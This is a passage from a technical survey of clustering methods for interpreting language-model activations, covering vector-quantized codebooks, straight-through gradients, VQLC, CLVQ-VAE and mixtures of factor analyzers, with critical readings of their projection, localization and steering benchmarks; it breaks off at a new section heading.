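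$$L = \lVert x - D(e_k)\rVert^2 + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z] - e_k\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert z - \mathrm{sg}[e_k]\rVert^2.$$

Here $D$ is the decoder, and $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) means that training treats the bracketed quantity as a constant. The first term is the reconstruction loss. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) describes the other two as a codebook loss, which moves the chosen vector towards the encoder output, and a commitment loss, which moves the encoder output towards the chosen vector. Apart from the factor $\beta$, both equal the k-means loss for that activation. The stop-gradients only separate the two updates, so that $\beta$ can weaken the encoder's update.

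The reconstruction loss has no gradient through the choice of $e_k$, so the *straight-through estimator* copies the gradient at the decoder's input back to the encoder's output. In code, this takes one line, which gives the decoder

$$z + \mathrm{sg}[e_k - z].$$

The value of this expression is $e_k$, but its derivative with respect to $z$ is 1.

*Towards Leveraging Sequential Structure in Animal Vocalizations* (2025) contrasts ordinary clustering with vector quantization, in which gradients propagate through the quantization step, although strictly speaking they bypass it. The study keeps its encoder frozen, so training only fits the codebook to the embeddings. The codebook loss is then the ordinary k-means loss, and the straight-through estimator has no encoder to train.

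### The moving average as online k-means

Many implementations drop the codebook loss and update the codebook with moving averages. For each vector $e$, they keep a running count $n$ and a running sum $m$. If a batch assigns $N$ encoder outputs with mean $\bar{z}$ to that vector, the update is

$$n' = \lambda n + (1-\lambda)N, \qquad m' = \lambda m + (1-\lambda)N\bar{z}, \qquad e' = \frac{m'}{n'}.$$

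Since $m = ne$, this can be rewritten as

$$e' = e + \eta\,(\bar{z} - e), \qquad \eta = \frac{(1-\lambda)N}{\lambda n + (1-\lambda)N}.$$

Each batch therefore moves the vector part of the way towards the mean of its new members. With $\lambda = 0$ and a batch that contains the whole dataset, $\eta$ is 1 and the formula is exactly the update step of k-means. With smaller batches, it is an online version of k-means. Classical online k-means averages all the members a centroid has ever had, whereas the moving average gives old members less and less weight, which is useful if the encoder is still changing.

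The studies below use $\lambda = 0.99$. A vector that receives its usual number of members then moves 1% of the way to their mean in each batch, and if that mean stays fixed, it covers 63% of the distance in 100 batches. The rate is the same for large and small clusters, which avoids the problem with a single learning rate described earlier.

### Why the substitute gradient is biased

A small example shows how the straight-through estimator can go wrong. Suppose the codebook contains the numbers 0 and 1, the decoder returns its input unchanged, and the correct output is 0.3. Choosing 0 gives a loss of 0.09 and choosing 1 gives a loss of 0.49, so the encoder output $z$ should stay below 0.5, the boundary between the two codes.

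Suppose $z = 0.35$. The quantizer maps $z$ to 0, where the gradient of the loss is $2(0 - 0.3) = -0.6$. The estimator applies this gradient to $z$, so training increases $z$. Once $z$ passes 0.5, the loss jumps to 0.49 and the gradient becomes 1.4, which pushes $z$ back. The encoder output therefore moves back and forth across the boundary.

The true gradient at any single point is zero, so a fairer comparison uses many encoder outputs. Let them be spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.6, which puts a fifth of them above the boundary. Shifting them all up by a small amount $\delta$ moves a further share $2\delta$ across it, and each of these adds 0.4 to the loss. The average loss therefore has a slope of 0.8. The average straight-through gradient is

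$$0.8 \times (-0.6) + 0.2 \times 1.4 = -0.2.$$

The gradient estimator is biased, and its estimate can have the wrong sign no matter how much data is used. It measures the slope of the loss at the chosen codebook vector, but the effect of changing the assignment is the difference in loss between two vectors. The slope and the difference have the same sign if the loss is nearly linear between neighbouring vectors, which is more likely if the vectors are close together than if, say, 400 of them have to cover a 768-dimensional space.

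The commitment loss reduces this problem. In the example, it pulls $z$ back towards 0 with a gradient of $2\beta z$, which stops $z$ before the boundary if $\beta$ is above 0.6. The studies below use smaller values, 0.1 and 0.25.

### Unused entries

A codebook vector that is never the nearest to any encoder output does not move, because its count and sum shrink by the same factor and their ratio stays the same. Meanwhile, the commitment loss pulls the encoder's outputs towards the vectors already in use. The codebook can collapse as a result, which *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* describes as a known problem of vector quantization in high-dimensional spaces.

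Researchers often measure codebook use by *perplexity*, the exponential of the entropy of the assignment frequencies. It equals $K$ if all entries are equally common and 1 if one entry receives every assignment. Garg and colleagues found a perplexity of 30 with 50 entries, 139 with 400 and 185 with 1,200, so most of the additional entries were rarely used. In separate runs with 400 entries, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 reduced the perplexity from 210 to 24. A commitment loss strong enough to keep encoder outputs away from the boundaries can therefore cause collapse.

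*VQEL* (2025) lists several remedies:

- starting the codebook from means of the data
- using a codebook with fewer dimensions
- adding a penalty that keeps codebook vectors close to perpendicular
- replacing entries that have gone unused for some time

Finite scalar quantization does without a learned codebook and instead rounds each coordinate to one of $L$ levels, so five coordinates with four levels each give 1,024 possible codes. It has no learned code vectors that can become outdated, but the codes form a fixed grid, and some cells may still be empty.

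Garg and colleagues initialize their codebook with k-means centroids. During training, they sample from the five nearest entries, with probabilities given by a softmax over squared distances. Sampling had little effect on perplexity, which was 211 with it and 207 when the nearest entry was always chosen. A likely reason is that squared distances in high dimensions often differ by much more than the temperature of 1, so sampling nearly always picks the nearest entry. The encoder mixes the original activation with a transformed copy, and limiting the copy's share to half had a larger effect, giving a final perplexity of 211, compared with 63 without the limit.

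Unused entries are not always a defect. Tamkin trained a small network with 10,000 entries in every codebook, but the codebooks in the MLP layers used only 11 to 1,027 of them. Starting with fewer entries made the network less accurate, and initializing the entries from k-means centroids did not help. In a model trained on children's stories, a few entries were very common and most were rare, much like words in ordinary text. Forcing clusters to be equal in size would prevent a codebook from matching these frequencies.

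### VQLC

Yu, Garg and colleagues present VQLC in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* as a scalable alternative to clustering a frozen model's activations. VQLC takes activations from the model's last layer. Its encoder and decoder each consist of a linear map plus a small nonlinear correction, and its codebook has 400 entries. Gradients train the encoder and decoder, and moving averages update the codebook. After training, a final pass averages the encoder outputs assigned to each entry. Each concept consists of this average and the tokens assigned to the entry.

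VQLC initializes its codebook with encoder outputs chosen one at a time, each as far as possible from those already chosen. If an entry is assigned no encoder outputs for 100 training steps, VQLC moves it to an encoder output that is far from that output's assigned codebook vector. Both rules cover unusual activations well, but they may also give entries to meaningless outliers.

VQLC took about 9 minutes and 2.5 GB of memory to cluster 500,000 tokens, using 2,048-dimensional activations from a Qwen model. K-means took about 7 minutes and 17.5 GB for the same number of tokens. Hierarchical clustering took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens, used 229 GB for 200,000, and failed on larger sets.

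VQLC therefore saves memory but not time. It saves memory by processing the activations in small batches, which k-means can also do. The moving-average update is itself a form of mini-batch k-means, so the comparison does not show that saving memory requires an encoder or a straight-through gradient.

### Removing a concept's direction

To test whether a concept matters, VQLC's developers and Garg and colleagues both remove its direction from an activation. For an activation $h$ and a concept vector $v$, the projection test computes

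$$h_\perp = h - \frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v.$$

The result is perpendicular to $v$. With $h = (4, 2)$ and $v = (2, 2)$, the fraction is 12/8, so the test subtracts (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1). If the output then changes a lot, the direction was important.

In the VQLC study, $h$ is the activation from which the language model makes its classification, and $v$ is the concept assigned to that activation. The table gives the average change in the model's confidence, and higher is better. The datasets contain movie reviews (positive or negative), online comments (toxic or not) and news articles on four topics.

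| Model | Dataset | VQLC | K-means | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Reviews | 0.495 | 0.508 | 0.502 |
| BERT | Comments | 0.479 | 0.482 | 0.480 |
| BERT | News | 0.749 | 0.504 | 0.748 |
| RoBERTa | Reviews | 0.493 | 0.499 | 0.484 |
| RoBERTa | Comments | 0.466 | 0.483 | 0.481 |
| RoBERTa | News | 0.726 | 0.718 | 0.722 |
| Llama-2-7B | Reviews | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| Llama-2-7B | Comments | 0.123 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
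| Llama-2-7B | News | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Reviews | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Comments | 0.168 | 0.157 | 0.167 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | News | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.196 |

VQLC has the highest score in seven settings and k-means in five. K-means wins four of its five on BERT and RoBERTa, always by less than 0.02. VQLC's average lead over k-means is 0.031, but about two thirds of this comes from BERT on news, where k-means scored unusually low. The k-means baseline assigns new tokens by cosine similarity, although standard k-means forms its clusters by Euclidean distance, and this mismatch may have lowered its scores. VQLC's advantage on Llama is more consistent, but the effects there are small.

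Some design choices matter as much as the choice of method. For Qwen on news, starting from a random codebook raised VQLC's score from 0.195 to 0.226, more than the gap between any two methods for that model and dataset. Leaving unused codebook entries in place lowered the score for RoBERTa on news only from 0.729 to 0.714.

The test also has a geometric weakness, because it removes VQLC's concept vectors, which are averages of encoder outputs, from the original activation. The encoder's output space and the original activation space have the same number of dimensions, but the loss does not require their axes to match.

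Three language models also ranked the methods' explanations. VQLC had the best average rank in eight of the twelve settings, hierarchical clustering in three and k-means in one. The published prompt has a field for each method's name, so it may have shown the models which explanations came from the new method.

Yu and colleagues also compared VQLC with public SAEs. They grouped tokens by their most active SAE direction and averaged the activations in each group. On all three datasets, removing these averages changed a newer Qwen model's confidence less than removing VQLC's concepts did. But switching off the five most active SAE directions themselves had a larger effect than VQLC on toxic comments (0.327 against 0.304). With Gemma on news, switching off even a single direction had a larger effect than VQLC (0.197 against 0.180).

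### CLVQ-VAE

CLVQ-VAE, by Garg and colleagues, predicts a higher layer from a discretised lower one. An autoencoder's codebook, by contrast, has to preserve whatever helps to reconstruct its own layer, including details that later layers don't use. For BERT and RoBERTa, CLVQ-VAE predicts layer 12 from layer 8. Its codebook has 400 entries, and its decoder is a six-layer transformer that also receives the encoder's outputs from before quantization.

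One experiment indicates what the straight-through gradient contributes. If the encoder passes activations on unchanged, the codebook is online k-means on the original activations, and only the decoder learns by gradient descent. The lowest validation loss was 0.045 in this setup, compared with 0.033 with the trained encoder. Training the encoder therefore improves the prediction, but the improvement may not come from the codebook, because the decoder also receives the encoder's improved outputs directly.

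As described earlier, Garg and colleagues apply the projection test to a whole sentence, using the codebook vector of its most influential token. The classifier whose accuracy they measure is a *probe*, a small network trained on the original activations. The headline result comes from RoBERTa on movie reviews:

| Direction removed | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|
| None | 87.8% |
| A random direction | 81.9% |
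| A codebook vector assigned to other tokens | 62.0% |
| Centroid from hierarchical clustering | 62.7% |
| Ten directions from a cross-layer SAE | 43.6% |
| Ten directions from a single-layer SAE | 22.2% |
| Codebook vector, single-layer version | 6.3% |
| Codebook vector, CLVQ-VAE | 5.9% |

The fall from 87.8% to 5.9% is the reported 93% relative drop. The single-layer version, which reconstructs layer 8 from itself, has a drop of 92.8%, so predicting a higher layer added almost nothing here. It helped much more on toxic comments, where RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 61.3% with CLVQ-VAE and only to 90.2% with the single-layer version. The cross-layer version produced the lower accuracy in nine of the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

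No method was best in every combination. CLVQ-VAE produced the lowest accuracy in five, hierarchical clustering in three, the single-layer codebook in two and SAEs in the other two, both with BERT. In those two, the cross-layer SAE reduced accuracy on movie reviews to 46.6%, compared with 53.1% for CLVQ-VAE, and the single-layer SAE reduced accuracy on news to 26.6%, compared with 64.9% for CLVQ-VAE. With Llama and Qwen, however, the SAEs had almost no effect.

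In a small study, 14 people guessed the model's predictions for 19 movie reviews from word clouds alone. They were right 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE's word clouds and 54% with those from hierarchical clustering. CLVQ-VAE's codebook entries often separate the classes: "entertainment" is assigned to a mostly negative entry in a negative review and to a mostly positive one in a positive review. Such entries make the prediction easy to guess, so the result isn't evidence that people would recognise a more specific concept in them.

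### What an accuracy of 6% shows

Positive and negative reviews are about equally common, so a probe with no information about sentiment would be right about half the time. The probe's accuracy after the projection was 5.9%, so reversing its answers would give 94.1%, which is higher than its accuracy on the original activations. The projection therefore moved most activations to the wrong side of the probe's boundary without erasing the information about sentiment.

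A shared offset can produce this effect. Suppose that positive sentences have the activation (10, 1), negative ones have (10, −1), and the probe classifies them by the sign of the second coordinate. A strongly positive word has the codebook vector (10, 2). Removing that direction from a positive sentence leaves approximately (0.19, −0.96), which the probe classifies as negative. By symmetry, the probe classifies a negative sentence as positive after (10, −2) is removed. Accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, although the two kinds of sentence are as easy to tell apart as before. If the offset (10, 0) is first subtracted from both the activations and the codebook vectors, removing the direction leaves (0, 0) in both cases, and the sentiment information is gone.

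The codebooks behind the headline result seem to share a large common component, as the average cosine similarity between their vectors was 0.75. In a version whose decoder received only the codebook vectors, the similarity was 0.92 and the accuracy was even lower, at 5.6%. That version did slightly better on this test, even though vectors that point in nearly the same direction can hardly represent distinct concepts. The SAEs in the comparison start by subtracting the mean activation, so the directions they remove may contain less of this common component, which could explain part of their disadvantage.

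Removing the chosen direction may also add information about a review's label. The test selects a token by its influence on the full model's prediction, and that token's codebook vector often belongs to one class. The test therefore often removes different vectors from positive and negative reviews. This may explain why, with a codebook between layers 4 and 8, the probe's accuracy on the same reviews unexpectedly rose from 53.7% to 70.7% after the removal. Garg and colleagues suggest instead that the removal took out noise.

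Other results also fell below chance. On news classification with four classes, RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 9.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. Removing a codebook vector assigned to other tokens reduced it to 28.6%, while removing a random direction left it at 68.8%, so much of the damage in that setting is not specific to the chosen concept. In eight of the nine settings with the other-vector control, removing the chosen vector did more damage than removing the others. But the control favoured vectors far from the chosen one, so it provides little evidence about whether the test can distinguish similar concepts.

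The 6% accuracy is good evidence that the removed direction strongly affects the probe, but not that the method found and erased a concept. Once accuracy is below chance (50%), a further fall does not make a method more faithful. If all results below chance count as equally good, both codebooks and both SAEs tie on movie reviews with RoBERTa. The test would be more informative if it subtracted the mean activation first and retrained the probe on the altered activations.

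### Codebooks inside a language model

VQLC and CLVQ-VAE leave the language model unchanged. Tamkin's Codebook Features (2023) makes vector quantization part of the model, through the fine-tuning with bottlenecks described earlier. Each codebook sits after an MLP layer or inside an attention head, and replaces the activation there with the sum of the $k$ codebook vectors closest to it by cosine similarity. The residual stream stays continuous.

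This is a severe restriction. Choosing 8 vectors out of 10,000 conveys at most 91 bits, whereas an activation of 1,024 numbers at 16-bit precision has 16,384. Tamkin fine-tuned models on the usual next-token loss, plus a term that keeps the codebook vectors close to the activations they replace. For a model with 410 million parameters on Wikipedia text, the accuracy of next-token prediction was:

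| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebooks | 50.5% |
| Codebooks in attention heads, $k = 64$ | 48.4% |
| Codebooks in attention heads, $k = 8$ | 46.7% |
| Codebooks after MLP layers, $k = 100$ | 42.5% |
| 160 million parameters, no codebooks | 46.8% |

With $k = 8$, the large model is about as accurate as one less than half its size. Using several smaller codebooks in parallel raised the MLP version's accuracy to 48.5%. The codebooks also made the model run 69% slower with a simple search for the best vectors and 51% slower with a faster search algorithm.

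Training the whole network was essential. When Tamkin froze the language model and trained only the attention codebooks, accuracy fell to 31.2%. With only the reconstruction term, it was 28.4%. The straight-through gradient is therefore useful here because it lets the rest of the network adapt to the codebooks. But the result also means the codebooks describe the original network poorly.

Tamkin trained a small transformer with codebooks on sequences from an artificial system with 100 states. Some codebook vectors identified individual states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Replacing one state's vectors with those of another changed the network's predictions to match the second state. However, only 63.7% of the steps the network generated were valid, compared with 96.8% without codebooks.

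In the Wikipedia model, activating football-related vectors at every token raised the share of generated texts about football from 7.5% to 95%. Tamkin picked these vectors partly by hand and identified the texts' topics with a simple word-based classifier. The experiment shows that the vectors affect the topic, but it doesn't show whether they control anything subtler.

Recent language models with internal codebooks were mostly built for other purposes. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) places a codebook between the encoder and decoder of T5, an older text model, to control the meaning of its output. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) is closer to Tamkin's design but aims to improve performance. Its model averages the activations of neighbouring tokens, quantizes the averages and learns to predict the next quantized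 average. A "concept" here is a compressed short stretch of text, and stretches that share a code need not have a common property that people can recognize.

The model splits each average into $S$ segments and gives each segment its own codebook of $N$ vectors, which allows $N^S$ combinations. Eight codebooks of 64 vectors would give about 280 trillion, so people could inspect all the individual vectors but not all the combinations. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a later version in which the part of the model that produces the next token also receives the original token activations. Information can therefore bypass the codebooks, so the codes alone would not be enough to account for the model's output.

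## Clusters with their own local subspaces

A codebook vector or a k-means centroid reduces a cluster to a single point and discards the differences between its members. A *mixture of factor analyzers* (MFA) keeps the main differences by giving each cluster a centre and the few directions in which its members vary most. *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (2012) credits the model to Ghahramani and Hinton (1996) and explains that it approximates a curved set of points with flat pieces.

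Shafran and colleagues appear to be the first to apply the model to language models. They start from k-means centroids and train all the parameters by gradient descent, so their study also gives some evidence of how much gradient descent improves on the k-means clusters.

### A Gaussian for each cluster

The model assumes that an activation in cluster $k$ has the form

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon.$$

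Here $\mu_k$ is the centre. The $R$ columns of $W_k$, called *loadings*, are the cluster's directions of variation, and $z$ contains $R$ random numbers that set how far the activation moves along each. The last term is independent noise in every coordinate. Its variances form a diagonal matrix $\Psi$, which all clusters share. The members of a cluster then form a Gaussian cloud with covariance

$$C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi,$$

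a matrix that describes how widely they spread in each direction. If cluster $k$ has weight $\pi_k$, the density of activations at $x$ is

$$p(x) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k), \qquad \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu, C) = \frac{e^{-\frac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^\top C^{-1}(x-\mu)}}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^d \det C}},$$

and Bayes' rule gives the probability that $x$ belongs to cluster $k$:

$$r_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)}.$$

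The exponent measures the distance to the centre relative to the cluster's spread. The determinant lowers the density of wide clusters, because they distribute the same probability over a larger volume. If the clusters have equal weights, no loadings and the same noise variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate, then $r_k$ is the soft k-means weight at a temperature of $2\sigma^2$. An MFA instead learns each cluster's spread from the data.

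The nearest centre can therefore lose. Let cluster A have its centre at (0, 0), with a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Let cluster B have its centre at (4, 0) and a variance of 0.25 along both. The weights are equal. For the point (2.5, 0):

| | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the centre | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Distance in standard deviations | 0.83 | 3 |
| Density at the centre | 0.053 | 0.637 |
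| Density at the point | 0.0375 | 0.0071 |
| Assignment probability | 0.84 | 0.16 |

K-means would put the point in B because B's centre is nearer. But B is so compact that the point is three standard deviations from its centre, which would be very unusual for a member of B, whereas the point is well within the normal range of A. On the line through the two centres, B is more probable only between 2.79 and 5.44. Beyond 5.44, A is more probable again, even though B's centre is still nearer. So the clusters of an MFA can have curved boundaries, and one cluster can surround another.

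### Splitting an activation into a centre and an offset

For a given cluster, the best estimate of $z$ and the resulting approximation of the activation are

$$\hat{z}_k = W_k^\top C_k^{-1}(x - \mu_k), \qquad x \approx \mu_k + W_k \hat{z}_k.$$

Suppose the shared noise in the example has variance 0.25. Cluster B then needs no loadings, and A has the loadings (2.96, 0) and (0, 0.87). The point (2.5, 0) splits into A's centre (0, 0), an offset of (2.43, 0) and a remainder of 0.07 that the model treats as noise. The full reconstruction averages over all clusters, weighted by their assignment probabilities, which gives (2.68, 0) here. In a space with thousands of dimensions, one cluster usually receives nearly all the probability, so averaging makes little difference.

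The individual loadings have no fixed meaning. Rotating them within the subspace they span gives the same covariance, so the data can't determine which rotation is right. A researcher can interpret the subspace and the positions of activations in it, but a name for a single loading may only reflect the rotation that training happened to produce.

### Gradient descent and its cost

Training minimises the average of $-\log p(x)$. For one activation, the gradient with respect to a centre is

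$$\frac{\partial(-\log p(x))}{\partial \mu_k} = -\,r_k(x)\, C_k^{-1}(x - \mu_k).$$

The assignment probabilities enter the gradient only as weights, as if they were constants, so no gradient has to pass through the assignments. This is why the older expectation-maximisation algorithm also works. Like k-means, it alternates between two steps: computing the probabilities, then re-estimating the clusters with those probabilities fixed. Gradient descent is optional, but it is convenient for large datasets and modern software.

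The likelihood also avoids some failures of earlier methods. The clusters have learned weights, so they don't need to be equally large. Because all clusters share the noise term, none can shrink onto one activation and reach an arbitrarily high density, a well-known problem with Gaussian mixtures.

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve mixtures, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 clusters, on layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. Each cluster had ten loadings. Each mixture learned from 100 million activations from The Pile, a large collection of text. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the centres and loadings of its largest mixture contain

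$$32{,}000 \times (1 + 10) \times 4{,}096 \approx 1.44 \text{ billion}$$

numbers. This is about 18% of the size of the language model, for a single layer, and takes 5.8 GB in single precision. An optimiser such as Adam would need about four times as much memory during training. An SAE with 131,072 directions, the size of the public one in the comparison, has about 1.1 billion numbers in its encoder and decoder, so the mixture isn't unusually large. Limiting each cluster to ten loadings is what makes it possible: a full covariance matrix would need 8.4 million numbers per cluster instead of 41,000.

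Computing an activation's density under every cluster takes roughly one multiplication per stored number, eleven times as many as finding the nearest of 32,000 centroids. If the backward pass takes twice as many multiplications as the forward pass, going through the 100 million activations once takes about $4 \times 10^{17}$ multiplications, compared with about $8 \times 10^{17}$ for running all of Llama on the same tokens. Clustering was a negligible part of the total computation in Exemplar Partitioning, but it is a substantial part here, so a faster method, such as evaluating only the clusters with nearby centres, would be useful.

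### Broad and narrow clusters

Shafran and colleagues sampled 250 clusters from a mixture and had a language model describe each one from 25 texts with high likelihood under it. A cluster counted as narrow if its texts shared a particular token or phrase, and as broad if they covered a theme. Three people who labelled 29 of the clusters agreed perfectly with one another and with the language model.

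The loadings often divide a cluster further. In Llama, moving an activation to the centre of a broad genre cluster promotes words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom", while separate loadings promote words for fantasy, television and detective stories. The loadings of a narrow cluster for the word "National" separate contexts such as historic registers, sports leagues and political bodies. With more clusters, the variation within each one depended more on meaning and less on features such as punctuation or capital letters. The evidence for this trend is weaker because human labellers agreed only modestly on which loadings were about meaning (a mean kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

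A single theme can also span several clusters. Happiness and surprise, for instance, have separate clusters in a larger neighbourhood of emotions. For 670 clusters from the 8,000-cluster mixtures, a language model judged whether the three clusters nearest to each one shared its theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. A single cluster may therefore cover only part of a concept.

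Shafran and colleagues also compared how much of each decomposition people could interpret. They split 50 activations into parts, labelled each part as interpretable or not, and weighted the parts by length. The interpretable share was 96% for MFA and 29% for SAEs. However, MFA splits an activation into only two parts, the centre and the offset. The centre is long because it includes the large component that all residual-stream activations share, so one correct description of the cluster can account for most of the score. The criteria also differed. An SAE direction counted as interpretable only if it had a published description that fitted the context, while the offset only had to place the activation among similar ones.

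The two-part description is simple because the model assumes that each activation comes from one cluster. An angry review of a French film can't belong fully to both a cluster for anger and one for France. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this with artificial data in which each point was a sum of points from several simple shapes. MFA recovered 38% of the variance of the individual contributions, compared with 53% for an SAE. When the researchers added the contributions of the learned subspaces instead of averaging them, recovery rose to 88%. MFA had found useful subspaces but combined them in the wrong way for such data. The experiment doesn't show whether real activations resemble these sums. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) makes the related point that each centre would represent one particular combination of concepts.

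### Finding the part of an activation that controls an answer

The localization tests come from MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Its RAVEL tasks concern facts about places, such as the continent a city is on. A method has to identify the part of the activation that encodes the continent. Replacing that part with the corresponding part from another city's activation should change the model's answer about the continent without changing its other answers. The MCQA task applies the same test to the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

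The clusters form without labels, but choosing the relevant parts requires them. For this, Shafran and colleagues used Desiderata-Based Masking (DBM), which learns from labelled examples which parts to swap. DBM applied to the model's ordinary neurons is also the strong supervised baseline. DAS, another supervised method, learns a new subspace for each task. The table gives accuracy in percent at each method's best layer:

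| Model | Task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma | MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
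| Llama | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama | MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beats the SAEs on all eight tasks and DBM on five. It even does slightly better than DAS on the two continent tasks. But for this test, Shafran and colleagues trained new mixtures on the benchmark's own training data rather than using the large ones described above. They used 25 or 50 clusters for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, and reported the best settings. The SAEs were trained on general text, so MFA had an advantage unrelated to clustering.

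A further experiment replaced the mixture with a single factor analyzer, which has one centre and one set of loadings for all activations. It matched MFA on RAVEL. MFA's five wins over DBM are all on RAVEL tasks, so they don't show that dividing the activations into clusters helps. On MCQA, the single analyzer reached about 35% for both models, far below MFA's 80.2% and 70.5%. Clustering therefore helps on MCQA, though MFA scores lower than DBM there.

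The local subspaces matter on MCQA, where accuracy in Gemma fell from 80% to 39% when DBM could use only the cluster centres. The same restriction hardly changed accuracy on RAVEL. Information about an answer's position apparently lies in the differences between activations in the same cluster, and a method that keeps only the nearest centre would lose it.

### Steering towards a centre

To steer the model towards a cluster, Shafran and colleagues move the activation at the last token part of the way to the centre:

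$$x' = (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_k.$$

For SAEs, the study instead multiplies a direction by a chosen strength and adds it to the activation. The model then continues the words "I think that". A language model rates the continuations from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they express the concept, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings. For each of 250 randomly chosen clusters or directions per layer, the study reports the best of about fifteen strengths.

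With Gemma, the median score for MFA was roughly twice that for the SAEs. With Llama, it was about a third higher, although layer 8 was an exception. Continuations steered by MFA expressed the concept better but were usually a little less fluent. Putting the concept in the prompt and using the supervised ReFT-r1 both worked better than either MFA or the SAEs. Increasing the number of clusters from 1,000 to 32,000 did not consistently improve the results.

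The way of intervening matters a great deal. In a preliminary test with 100 clusters at layer 18 of Gemma, moving the activation towards the centre scored 0.24 on average, while adding the centre to it scored 0.124. The SAE directions scored 0.195 when added and 0.177 when used as targets. Moving towards a centre makes sense because activations occur there. These averages are low on a scale up to 2, and the gap between the methods is smaller than the medians in the main test suggest.

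The comparison also depends on the descriptions, because each method has its own concepts and the rating measures how well the text fits a concept's description. Shafran and colleagues wrote new descriptions for their clusters from high-likelihood texts, but took the SAE descriptions from a public database. A better description, or a broader concept that is easier to mention, would raise the score even if steering did not improve.

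Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, give every method the same six concepts, such as animals, countries and days of the week. They trained mixtures with 9,000 clusters and used labelled examples to select one cluster per concept. They then moved activations towards random points in that cluster and rated the text for concept, fluency, obedience to the prompt and variety. On this benchmark, which also runs from 0 to 2, the average scores for Gemma-3-1B were:

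| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| SAE directions | 0.99 |
| Random points around the mean of the concept's examples | 1.39 |
| MFA | 1.40 |
| One factor analyzer fitted to the concept's examples | 1.58 |

MFA again beats the SAE, but so does scattering points evenly around a mean, with no learned directions. For this model, most of the benefit seems to come from where the points are centered. The even scatter does much worse in the three other models, so learned directions can matter too. The single factor analyzer had the advantage of learning from examples of each concept, whereas the mixture learned from general text.

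MFA is also less dependable than its average suggests. For days of the week, it scored between 1.34 and 1.55 in three models, but only 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the SAE scored 1.40. Appapogu and colleagues use just one cluster per concept, so MFA possibly scored low because the days are spread over several clusters in that model.

### The k-means start and the gradient training

The k-means start has a measurable benefit. Shafran and colleagues compared it with starting the centres at randomly chosen activations and at entirely random positions:

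| Starting centres | Training steps | Distance between final centres (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| K-means centroids | 28,008 | 108 ± 65 |
| Randomly chosen activations | 26,136 | 144 ± 106 |
| Random positions | 38,880 | 72 ± 10 |

Both random starts ended with a lower likelihood than the k-means start, so gradient descent didn't make up for a poor start. Entirely random centres stayed at similar distances from one another, which suggests that they never spread out to cover the data properly. However, choosing activations at random takes much less compute than running k-means, and the study doesn't compare how well the resulting clusters work for steering or localization.

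Training after initialization improves reconstruction. On new text from Wikipedia, replacing each activation with its nearest k-means centroid gave a squared error 1.3 to 1.5 times that of an MFA with the same number of clusters. Some improvement is inevitable, because the MFA uses ten more numbers to describe each activation. But an MFA with 1,000 clusters also had no higher error than k-means with 32,000 clusters at any of the four layers, though it stores only 11,000 vectors, about a third as many. At layer 22 of Llama, the error was 0.064 for the MFA and 0.066 for k-means. Local subspaces therefore describe the activations efficiently. The SAEs had lower errors than the MFAs in most cases, but not at layer 8 of Llama, where every MFA did better, or against the largest MFA at layer 18 of Gemma.

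Low error on ordinary text doesn't guarantee low error on unusual activations. The assignment probabilities always sum to one, so an activation far from every cluster can still be assigned to one of them with high probability. In the two-cluster example, the point (0, 10) belongs to A with probability almost 1, although it is ten standard deviations from A's centre. The total density $p(x)$ is tiny there, so a researcher can use it to flag such cases.

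The steering results provide less evidence about the effect of gradient training, because they use only the centres, which began as k-means centroids, and the study includes no steering test with the original centroids. The subspaces could be tested directly, and just as simply, by running k-means and then PCA within each cluster, which would give every cluster a centre and ten directions without gradient descent. If these clusters worked as well as the trained ones for steering and localization, the gain would come from the local subspaces rather than from training them with gradients.

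## Differentiating through a clustering solver

Gradient descent directly adjusts the centres and loadings of a mixture of factor analyzers. Other methods run a clustering algorithm to completion and calculate how the resulting clusters would change if the activations changed. A loss on those clusters can then train the network that produced the activations. For example, if the algorithm separates two activations that a person considers alike, a penalty can change the network's representation until the algorithm groups them together.

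### Single linkage as a forest

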